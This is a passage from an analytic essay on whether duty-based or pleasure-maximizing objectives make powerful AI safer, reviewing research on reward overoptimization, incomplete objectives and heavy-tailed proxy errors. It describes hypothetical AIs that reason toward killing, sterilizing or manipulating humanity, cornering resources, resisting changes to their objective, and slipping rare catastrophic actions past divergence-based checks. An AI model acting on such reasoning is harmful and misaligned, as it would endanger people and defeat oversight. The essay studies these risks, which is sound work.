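If you stay at home, other children will be born and will also suffer. But many deontologists hold that causing a harm is worse than allowing one, and by staying at home you only allow it. So, according to the argument, you should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill don't recommend this. They want to force deontologists to revise their theory or accept much stronger duties toward the distant future. D'Alessandro thinks the philosopher Charlotte Unruh is right to reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behavior doesn't raise anyone's risk of being harmed. An AI with the unrevised theory could not use her reply.

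### What an agent might do about it

An AI that accepted these arguments might refuse to help anyone have children, do as little as possible, or shut itself down. D'Alessandro doesn't rule this out, but notes that people would replace a machine that refused most requests. If AIs kept switching themselves off, designers might also build later ones that couldn't. Over time, the AIs still running would be those that acted on their moral beliefs in other ways.

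Deontologists have a stronger reply, which is that their rules are agent-relative. A rule against killing forbids me to kill, but it doesn't require me to reduce the number of killings in the world. I must not kill one person even to stop someone else from killing five. An AI with such rules would not kill people to stop them from having children, even if it thought that having children was wrong.

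D'Alessandro answers that an agent-relative rule still covers the agent's own future acts. Suppose an AI expects people to use it to colonize the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds. By its own standards, it would then be guilty of creating vast numbers of beings who suffer. Its actions now depend on how it interprets its duty.

If the AI wants to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, killing or disabling everyone now could be the best choice. It would wrong about 10¹⁰ people to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more people, which is at least ten trillion for each person killed. Several philosophers hold that we should violate a few rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating more later. If the AI instead wants to avoid future wrongs without committing any now, it can't kill, but it might decide that painless sterilization is permissible.

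Ross's theory, which the Andersons chose, leads to the same conclusion. Its duties can outweigh one another, so an AI could recognize a strong duty not to harm people alive today and an even stronger one not to create far more people who will suffer.

An AI might also care whether other people follow the rules. It seems odd to think that killing is terrible when you do it but not to care whether others do it. To prevent future violations, such an AI could leave everyone unharmed and try to persuade us to stop having children. It would only have to convince a few leaders who could persuade or coerce everyone else. It might also legally buy most of the world's essential resources and refuse to sell them at prices families could afford.

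D'Alessandro discusses several more objections to this account:

- Future versions of the AI may not be the same agent, and a person has no special duty to prevent the crimes of a clone. He replies that a modified AI may be more like the person who wakes up after your brain surgery. If you expected an operation to turn you into a sadistic murderer, you would feel responsible for preventing it.
- Deontologists would forbid manipulation. He agrees that they would, but thinks it is hard to separate manipulation from honest persuasion by a speaker with superhuman skill and a detailed knowledge of the audience.
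- If people freely chose extinction, it might not be a tragedy. He compares the choice to a suicide under heavy social pressure, which is voluntary in a sense and still tragic.

Some of these plans resemble maximizing pleasure more than others. An AI that counts the wrongs it expects to commit and chooses the plan with the smallest total has turned its duties into an outcome-based objective. It would kill because an enormous number in its calculation outweighs all of us, as the strong-optimization explanation predicts. A strict prohibition on killing would prevent this, but the AI could still persuade us or buy up farmland.

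The argument also depends on the AI following its moral theory literally. D'Alessandro suspects that most people who learned that their favorite moral theory allowed human extinction would conclude that the theory was wrong. He thinks we can't rely on an AI to do the same. If an AI did doubt its principles when they had terrible implications, most of his scenarios would be much less likely, but so would the one in which a hedonistic AI converts us all into hedonium.

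### Consent and numbers

Contractualism is a form of deontology that bases morality on principles people could reasonably agree to. It may not be safer, even though few people would agree to their own extinction. Most contractualists hold that we may not seriously harm someone without their consent, and a person who doesn't exist yet can't consent to the pains of life. Remaining childless wrongs nobody, because someone who is never born has no rights to violate.

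The AI's behavior then depends largely on which objections it considers reasonable. If it is certain of its principles and thinks they forbid having children, it may regard everyone who disagrees as irrational and ignore them. D'Alessandro also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who looked for a contractualist objection to voluntary extinction and found no obvious one.

The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers matter. Each person suffers only their own harm, he argued, so the deaths of ten people are no worse than the death of one. His followers disagree about what to do when we can save either a few people or many. Some would save the many, some would choose arbitrarily, some would toss a fair coin, and some would weight the coin by the number of people on each side.

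The weighted coin is the safest of the methods that leave the choice to chance, and it would almost never choose extinction over a headache. But if the choice were between losing all of humanity and losing half of it, a weighted coin would give extinction a one-in-three chance, and a fair coin would make it one in two. Saving the many would avoid this gamble. But that rule covers only cases where the harms are of the same kind, and it doesn't prevent an AI from valuing some other goal more than all human lives.

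### Repairing the duties

The most obvious fix is to add strict safety rules that override every other duty. D'Alessandro doubts that this is easy, because nearly every action has some tiny chance of causing serious harm. A rule against any such risk would forbid nearly everything. A rule could instead forbid only actions with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, but it would not help an AI choose between two forbidden options, one likely to kill a thousand people and the other likely to kill everyone. Philosophers are still working on theories that handle such cases, and none is widely accepted.

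Designers could also weaken the asymmetry. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, the life with 100 units of pleasure and 30 of pain would score 100 − 60 = 40, and the AI would have no objection to children. But the closer the weights are to equal, the more the theory resembles the utilitarian sum it was meant to replace. D'Alessandro also considers a libertarian version that forbids using people without their consent. It might permit having children, though libertarians disagree about this, and it would have trouble stopping a monopolist who bought up a vital resource.

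D'Alessandro claims only that many natural versions of deontology are unsafe, and he expects that some set of moral rules would be safe. The case against pleasure is stronger, because a strong optimizer that maximizes pleasure would destroy us on almost any interpretation of its goal if hedonium is possible. A strong optimizer that follows duties would do so only if it accepted a disputed argument about procreation and interpreted its responsibility for the future in particular ways. Replacing hedonism with duties would therefore probably reduce the danger, but nobody should accept the remaining risk if human extinction is at stake.

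### Duties and the imitation of people

Machine learning researchers sometimes use "deontological" for objectives that evaluate actions rather than outcomes, such as imitating people. These objectives have little to do with moral duties, and both deontological and consequentialist moral theories can be paired with either kind of objective.

| | Scores results | Scores actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Produce the most pleasure | Choose as a kind utilitarian would |
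| **Duty-based** | Minimize the number of promises broken | Choose as a conscientious person would |

Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, taught moral behavior with an objective that evaluates actions. They calculated how a selfish player and a morally motivated player would each act in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to reproduce those moves, so the model only had to copy the results of optimization the researchers had already done.

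Imitation may be safer than pursuing a result because it requires less search. An AI that wants the most pleasure benefits from considering plans that nobody has tried, such as making hedonium. An AI that wants to act as a utilitarian nurse would act gives those plans a very low score, since no nurse would choose them. It also inherits the nurse's ordinary aversion to killing, even if her stated principles would sometimes permit it. A rule against lying, by contrast, limits what an AI may say but leaves it free to search for extraordinary plans that involve no lies.

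Oesterheld mentions a similar advantage for simple rules. Machine ethicists have liked such rules because a machine can follow them without calculating distant consequences, so people can predict its behavior. That advantage is lost when the AI starts to reason about how its present actions will affect its future compliance, as D'Alessandro's AI does. Imitation also has limits, since an imitator will copy people's faults and be of little help with problems that no person can solve.

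### Training language models on different theories

Several research teams have trained the same model on different moral theories and compared the results. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used a small version of Gemma 2, Google's open large language model (LLM), with about two billion parameters. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program that copied the model's previous move. In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect. The researchers varied how they rewarded the model.

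| Model's move | Opponent's move | Selfish reward (model's points) | Utilitarian reward (both players' points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

A duty-based reward left out the points and subtracted 3 whenever the model defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round. Another reward combined this penalty with the selfish points. Every version also subtracted 6 if the model answered with anything other than one of the two permitted moves. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five games each, and the researchers repeated it five times with different random starting points.

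The selfish model learned to defect. The model with the duty learned to avoid the forbidden move nearly 100 percent of the time, and it learned to prefer cooperation in general, although the duty allowed it to punish a defector. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate because, as the table shows, cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does. The duty-based and utilitarian models therefore behaved similarly in this game.

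The two models behaved somewhat differently when Tennant and colleagues tested them on four other games. The model with the duty kept to its norm almost perfectly. The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated, even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total for the two players. It seems to have learned to cooperate because that produced the highest total in training, and it kept cooperating when that was no longer true. A strong optimizer with a utilitarian objective would have defected in that game.

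For *MoralReason* (2025), An and Du started with 680 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, pick the action favored by utilitarianism, by duty-based ethics, and by virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, while the other two theories' answers were to refuse. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas in which the theories disagreed, trained a four-billion-parameter model called Qwen3 on 119 of them, and tested it on 50 others.

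The model gained 3 points for choosing the theory's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each term it used from a list of words associated with the theory, up to 2 points, so that fluent moral vocabulary could not make up for the wrong choice. To compare the theories, An and Du scored how strongly the model leaned toward each one, with the three scores adding up to 1.

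| Theory used in training | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The calculation behind the 0.964 score exaggerates differences between the theories, so the score does not mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96 percent of the time. The table also reports each model's best result on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the models look better than they otherwise would, and the duty-based model got worse after peaking halfway through. Still, utilitarianism was easier to teach than duty in this experiment. This may reflect the labels more than the theories, since the duty and virtue answers were often the same.

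Neither experiment tests the theories in a strong optimizer. Gemma and Qwen3 always chose between two options that someone else had written, which is 1 bit of selection, the same as when JEREMY chooses between the party and the sick friend. Gemma could remember only one previous move, and neither model could propose a third option or change anything outside the exercise. Their good behavior is consistent with each of the competing explanations. It shows that training can shift a small model toward a chosen theory, which is part of what we assume when we compare theories in a powerful agent.

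Even that assumption can fail, depending on who supplies the reward. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes an AI driver that was supposed to minimize casualties in unavoidable crashes. After two million steps of training with human feedback, it made the utilitarian choice in only 42.5 percent of tests. In about half of the scenarios, it sacrificed itself when minimizing casualties required a different choice, because the people rating its decisions preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering the harm toward someone. When the researchers removed the human ratings and trained the driver directly on the utilitarian answers, its accuracy reached 90.3 percent.

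## Is the fault in having one value or in leaving values out?

Duty-based ethics differs from hedonism in so many ways that replacing one with the other can't show which feature of hedonism causes harm. Critics make at least three complaints about a pleasure-maximizing objective: it includes only one value, it reduces every option to one number, and it leaves out things that people care about. A designer could fix one of these problems without fixing the others. For example, if the designer added knowledge as a second value, the objective would still reduce every option to one number and leave out friendship.

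*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) treats the first two complaints as one by calling a reinforcement learning agent "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", whatever its reward measures. But such an agent may have only the arithmetic in common with Bentham's theory, as does a spam filter that minimizes its errors.

### Dividing the world's resources

Suppose an agent controls all the world's resources. It uses a share s to produce pleasure and the rest, 1 − s, for everything else people care about. The table shows how good the result is according to two invented formulas for true value.

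| Share for pleasure (s) | Value if it is √(s(1 − s)) | Value if it is √s + √(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the formula that multiplies the values together, pleasure is worthless without the others, much as a left shoe is useless without a right one, but in the formula that adds them, more pleasure can partly make up for losing the others.

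An agent that maximizes pleasure goes to s = 1 in both cases. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the world better, so observers would have reason to be pleased with the agent, but every step beyond 0.5 makes the world worse. Giving the agent diminishing returns on pleasure would not help, because √s is also highest at s = 1. Diminishing returns can hold an agent back only if something else in its objective competes for the same resources.

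If the agent's objective is the true value, it stops at 0.5, however powerful it is. This objective still gives every option a single number. So in this example, neither using a single number nor optimizing strongly is harmful by itself.

Suppose people care about pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and true value is the cube root of the product of the three shares. The designers forget friendship and have the agent maximize the square root of the product of the other two shares.

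| Pleasure | Knowledge | Friendship | Agent's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

This agent has two values and fails just as the pleasure maximizer did. A longer list of values would also be unsafe if it still left something out, and so would Ross's list of seven duties if there is an eighth.

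The damage depends on how well the values on the list can replace the missing one. If true value is the sum of the three square roots, the best possible world scores 1.73, the agent with two values reaches 1.41, and the pleasure maximizer reaches 1.00. In this case, each additional value helps, and leaving one out does significant damage but isn't a disaster.

### Optimizing an incomplete objective

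*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved an early general result about incomplete objectives. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but can change the world only by giving a robot an objective that leaves some of them out. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to take from one attribute to increase another. It keeps raising its score on the objective until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

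The example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality. Under the resource limit, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The starting amounts below are invented, but the formulas come from the example.

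| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system's score and the designers' utility rise together. Then the score rises slowly from 10 to 14.1 while utility falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the same thing eventually happened whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

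Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the human's welfare below any chosen level. The proof picks such a level and considers only the states of the world that the human rates at least that high. One of these states gives the robot its highest score within the group. But the robot can always score slightly higher by taking a little more from an attribute its objective leaves out and spending it on one the objective includes. Higher scores are therefore possible outside the group, and a robot that gets close enough to its best possible score has to leave the states the human finds acceptable.

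One condition of the theorem is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Suppose pleasure and friendship can total at most 10, and negative friendship means hostility. If the human's utility is the sum of the two, the robot can trade friendship for pleasure without limit while utility stays at 10, so both the condition and the theorem's conclusion fail.

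Suppose each lost unit of friendship hurts more than the one before and each gained unit of pleasure helps less, as in the formula −e^(−pleasure) − e^(−friendship).

| Pleasure | Friendship | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | −5 | −148 |
| 20 | −10 | −22,026 |

The other condition is that at least one forgotten attribute can fall far enough. If friendship could not go below zero, the robot in this table could not lower utility past about −1.

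If a pleasure maximizer turned everyone into hedonium, friendship would fall to zero but no lower, because there would be no people left to become enemies. If human values can't fall below zero in this way, the theorem doesn't show that the loss is unlimited. People could still lose nearly everything they care about, as in the row of the first table where s = 1.

### Remedies that depend on people

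Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out how to prevent these losses. If the robot kept every forgotten attribute unchanged, any improvement in its score would be a real improvement for the human. This is difficult because the robot would have to protect many things that nobody had specified.

The human could instead change the objective from time to time, or turn the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot can be arbitrarily wasteful, destroying a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score. Against the worst such robot, the human's best move is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is "efficient", meaning that it lowers attributes left out of its objective only to raise those in it. The human can then list the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, let the robot work for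 a while, and revise the list before the robot goes too far.

This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. A powerful pleasure maximizer would have reason to stop them.

Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the objective contains only the attribute that currently matters most per unit of resources and the one that matters least, and the robot leaves everything else alone. Suppose pleasure, knowledge and friendship have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and value is the sum of their square roots. Friendship matters most and pleasure least, so the robot evens them out at 0.35 each. This first step raises value from 1.64 to almost the maximum of 1.73. The robot then evens out knowledge with one of the others, giving shares of 0.325, 0.325 and 0.35. The objective never contains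 more than two of the three values. The human needs to know what matters at each step, which is easier to judge for a familiar world than for one full of new kinds of minds.

### Complete lists that still go wrong

Including every value in the objective would not guarantee safety, because the objective might still weigh them wrongly. Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives that omit something entirely, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) took up this criticism.

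In the resource example, suppose the agent's objective is twice the share s for pleasure plus the share for everything else. At s = 0.5 it scores 1.5, and at s = 1 it scores 2, so the agent puts everything into pleasure. The objective includes both values, and more of either always raises the score, but if true value is the product of the two, the outcome is still worthless.

Cross and colleagues consider the outcomes in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. They proved that if people would rate even one of these outcomes as terrible, some objective that includes all their values leads a strong enough optimizer to that outcome. In their example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Some ways of weighting the two would make the agent sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

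A complete list does give some protection, because the agent never wastes anything it could have used to improve one value without reducing the others. Cross and colleagues also acknowledge that they show only that such bad objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

An objective can also go wrong by including something that isn't valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent gets a large reward at a final goal, then must wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get the reward again. The agent can also stay at an intermediate goal, which is only useful for reaching the final one. Suppose the final goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, so the agent averages about 0.1 per step. If the designers add a small bonus of 5 per step at the intermediate goal, the agent gets fifty times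 as much reward by staying there forever. A designer who added "money" to a list of human values might get a similar result.

Some scoring errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no ranking, so optimization can't exploit the mistake. Whether an error matters depends on how it relates to the options that optimization favors. Forgetting a value would do no harm if the best way to increase the other values also increased the forgotten one. This may be roughly true of pleasure and friendship today, because friends are one of the most reliable sources of pleasure, but it would stop being true once an agent could make hedonium.

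Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out this possibility because every attribute in it competes with the others for resources, so it describes a very powerful agent better than it describes today's systems. Marklund and colleagues, who proved their own theorems later, say it is still unclear whether scenarios like the model's are easy to avoid.

### Whether one number is enough

All the agents so far rank their options by a single number, which some researchers think is a mistake in itself. *Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward, defined as a single number. It describes an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To do well, the agent might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help, or set up a company. Silver and his co-authors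 thought a single number could cover many goals because it could be a weighted combination of them.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximizer that AI safety researchers warn about. They argued for giving agents a separate score for each goal.

One concerns weighted sums. Suppose an agent has three possible plans, which score differently on safety and pleasure.

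| Plan | Safety | Pleasure | Weighted sum (half each) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only safety | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Only pleasure | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

No choice of weights makes the balanced plan win, because one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5. Yet many people would prefer the balanced plan. Vamplew and colleagues are right that this is a serious limit on weighted sums. But the product of the scores is also a single number, and the balanced plan has the highest product.

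Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the agent usually gets a reward at every step and adds them up. Suppose it earns 10 points for safety and 0 for pleasure on Monday, then 0 for safety and 10 for pleasure on Tuesday. Multiplying each day's scores gives 0 for both days, but multiplying the two-day totals gives 100. Scoring each completed plan as a whole can therefore capture a preference for balance that a simple daily reward misses. Cross and colleagues note that later work, using specific formal definitions, has challenged the claim that reward can fully describe human preferences.

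Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, in which no amount of one good can make up for any loss of another. A single number can't represent such a priority if both goods vary continuously, but it can when the options are limited. For example, if pleasure never exceeds 999 points and safety comes in whole points, an agent can put safety first by adding 1,000 times its safety score to its pleasure score. But a pleasure maximizer might find a plan worth a million points of pleasure, which would outweigh a loss of 999 points of safety. The formula would then fail once the agent was powerful enough to find such plans, which is when people would most need it to work.

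Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company work on different time scales, and the value the brain assigns to food or water changes with the state of the body. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet it has produced animals with many separate drives. They accept that an artificial agent with a single reward could conceivably develop several internal goals in the same way, but think it is more practical to design them in from the start.

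Their strongest argument is about human oversight. If a system keeps a separate score for each goal, people can see which goal it sacrificed and change the balance without retraining it from scratch. The system can also notice when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. The system recognizes an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, so it asks a responsible person or shuts down safely. A single total score would hide this uncertainty. They admit that a superhuman AI might deceive its overseers, and that its reasoning might be too complicated for them to follow.

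The agent still has to choose, and in their proposal a "utility function" can make the choice by combining the scores. An agent that kept separate scores for pleasure and knowledge would ignore friendship as completely as one that combined them. Separate scores make omissions easier for people to find and correct, which is a good reason to use them, but they don't supply the missing value.

### Language models with two goals

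Designers who include several values also need the machine to act on them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran each model ten times on each of several simple 100-step tasks. At every step, the model saw the current numbers and the reward for its last action.

In some tasks, the goal was to keep a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature, so too much was as bad as too little. Both models mostly succeeded with one such quantity but often failed with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above the target for one quantity at step 28. It then added 15, 20 and 25 units in successive steps and kept raising the amount it added, with few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units and was almost 11,000 above the target.

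Another task had the model divide ten units per step between two goods. Each good brought smaller rewards as the model accumulated more of it, so a balance was best. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, then drifted toward one good and gave it everything from step 11 onward. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. If the reward had been the sum of the two square roots, this would have earned 45.2, compared with 49.6 for an even split. Hinting that balance mattered improved the results, but some runs still failed.

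The models in these runs were not optimizing their rewards well, although their behavior resembled that of the runaway optimizers in the AI safety literature. GPT-4o mini's objective included both quantities and penalized excess, so each extra unit above the target lowered its reward. Neither having only one value nor leaving one out therefore explains the failure.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, suggests several explanations. The models may fall back on unlimited maximization because of how developers trained them. If training combined several goals in a weighted sum, a model could often do well enough by concentrating on one. The models may also copy the patterns in their own earlier answers. Copying seems at least as likely an explanation for the run that went 15, 20, 25, since one would expect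 a text predictor to continue a simple sequence. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's results also can't show how common the problem is. They published examples of failures without total scores, some runs succeeded until the end, and newer models might behave differently. *Vending-Bench*, a test their post cites in which models run a simulated vending machine, suggests that long tasks can go wrong in other ways too. Every model had some runs that derailed, for reasons such as misreading delivery schedules and forgetting orders.

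### What this means for monism

A theory can recognize one value and leave nothing out, or recognize many and still be incomplete.

| | Something is missing | Nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **One value** | Pleasure, if friendship also matters in itself | Pleasure, if hedonism is true |
| **Several values** | Pleasure and knowledge, if friendship also matters in itself | Every value, with the right trade-offs |

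The harm in the resource example, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, comes from leaving values out. A monist theory, which recognizes only one value, leaves values out only if there is more than one. Oesterheld's preference utilitarianism is also monist, but it would give weight to friendship, knowledge and freedom because people want them. It may have other faults, but its single value covers far more of what people care about than pleasure does.

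These models, like that of Marklund and colleagues, can't show whether hedonism is true. A hedonist would replace both formulas in the first table with s. The pleasure maximizer would then be right to go to s = 1, and an agent that stopped at 0.5 would waste half the possible value.

Someone who is unsure which formula is correct can compare the losses from choosing wrongly. If hedonism is true, dividing the resources equally loses half of what was possible. If pleasure is worthless without the other things, devoting everything to pleasure loses all of it. If pleasure can partly replace them, as in the formula that adds square roots, devoting everything to pleasure loses only about 29 percent, so equal division, which could lose half, is the riskier choice. The argument against a pleasure-only objective therefore depends less on the number of values than on how bad a world full of pleasure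 would be without the others.

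## Does weaker optimization remove the danger?

To see how much of the danger comes from strong optimization, we can weaken the optimization and keep the objective fixed. In the example of dividing the world's resources, an agent that pursued only pleasure made the world better until pleasure took more than half of them. An agent with the same faulty objective, but too weak to pass that point, would have done only good.

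### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers as a proxy for people's judgment. Asking people to rate enough answers to measure the gap between the score and their judgment would be expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the proxy models that learned from its choices had between 3 million and 3 billion. Since the gold model could score any answer, the researchers could track its score alongside the proxy's.

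The simplest way to optimize was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moved the model from its original behavior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is about ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. They called its square root d, and found that the true reward followed a simple formula:

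true reward = d(a − bd)

Here a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Both depend on the proxy. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

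The reward peaks at d = a ÷ 2b = 5 and returns to 0 at d = a ÷ b = 10. Optimizing further makes the answers worse than they were at the start. Many of the real proxies were much less accurate than this imaginary one, so the researchers could observe the true reward falling. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues blame two kinds of error in the proxy. Some errors are random, so the highest-scoring answer tends to owe part of its score to luck. Random errors alone slow the rise in true reward but never reverse it. True reward falls because the proxy also relies on patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the proxy may keep scoring them higher after the extra words stop helping.

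They also optimized by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The true reward again rose and then fell, but d had to be much larger for the same effect. A limit on d that is safe for one method may therefore be useless or needlessly strict for another.

One result counts against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a proxy more. The true score of a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of a model with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same for both. But the researchers compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

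### How much data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

The best true reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is extremely slow. If the gain follows that rule exactly, doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. The rule still fit when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for a plain logarithm and 57 percent for growth in proportion to the data. The peaks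 are only the best results among 8,192 answers, so a good proxy might have peaked later.

Aouad and colleagues back this up with a theorem. In their model, the gain can't exceed a limit set by the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They conclude that developers should let the permitted divergence grow only as fast as that logarithm. In the same model, though, true reward would level off and never fall if the proxy scored each answer at its average true reward given the comparisons. True reward declines when the proxy confidently overrates unfamiliar answers, as a pleasure maximizer's objective may do with hedonium.

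### Rare, enormous errors

KL divergence is an average over everything a system does, so it can stay tiny while the system occasionally does something outrageous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how bad the results can be. It treats a proxy's score as the true value plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial market returns have heavy tails.

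Suppose an ordinary answer has a 1 in t² chance of an error larger than t. A system could answer normally almost all the time but raise that chance to 10 in t.

| Size of error (t) | Ordinary chance | Raised chance | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | About 20 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | About 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | About 20 | 0.00015 |

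The gain is all error. As t grows, the system gets the same higher score while its behavior gets closer to the original, so no limit on KL divergence, however strict, rules this out. The system could make the gain arbitrarily large by choosing a number larger than 10.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If they are also independent of the true value, Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the limit raises the true value without end. They examined two open reward models, one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the other with 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best string they found 1 percent of the time would raise a system's score by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of more than 13. But they could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and future objectives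 may have heavier tails. Even for heavy-tailed errors, they proved only that bad policies exist, not that training would find one.

If Kwa and colleagues' results for independent, light-tailed errors described real reward models, the true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the errors were not independent, so the answers the proxy overrated most were also worse than average.

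A pleasure maximizer's utility could have much heavier tails than a reward model's scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hedonium factory would produce 10³⁰ units of pleasure, and that an ordinary decision has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of leading to one. An agent that raised the chance to one in a billion would expect to gain 10²¹ units per decision, while its KL divergence from ordinary behavior would be less than a ten-millionth per decision. It would pass almost any test of whether it acted like a normal person, but over a billion decisions it would probably build the factory.

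### Settling for enough

A designer might instead have the machine satisfice, which means choosing an option that meets some standard even if a better one exists. *Do machines have prima facie duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) proposes this as an alternative to the duties that the Andersons took from Ross. Its theory, satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, keeps the claim that happiness is the only good thing. A choice is adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy.

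HedonMed, an imagined medical robot, would find every adequate action, treat any one of them as binding, and carry it out, even if doing so broke one of Ross's duties. If it ran short of time or information, it would use ordinary moral rules of thumb until it could finish calculating.

A satisficer may choose any option that meets its standard, and those options may include extreme actions. Suppose the standard is 1,000 units of pleasure. A free concert that produces 1,200 units meets it, and so does a hedonium factory, so a satisficer has no reason to prefer the concert. If it must also be 99 percent sure of meeting the standard, it might even have a reason to avoid the concert. Rain could spoil a concert, while an agent that had taken control of everyone's brain could be nearly certain of success.

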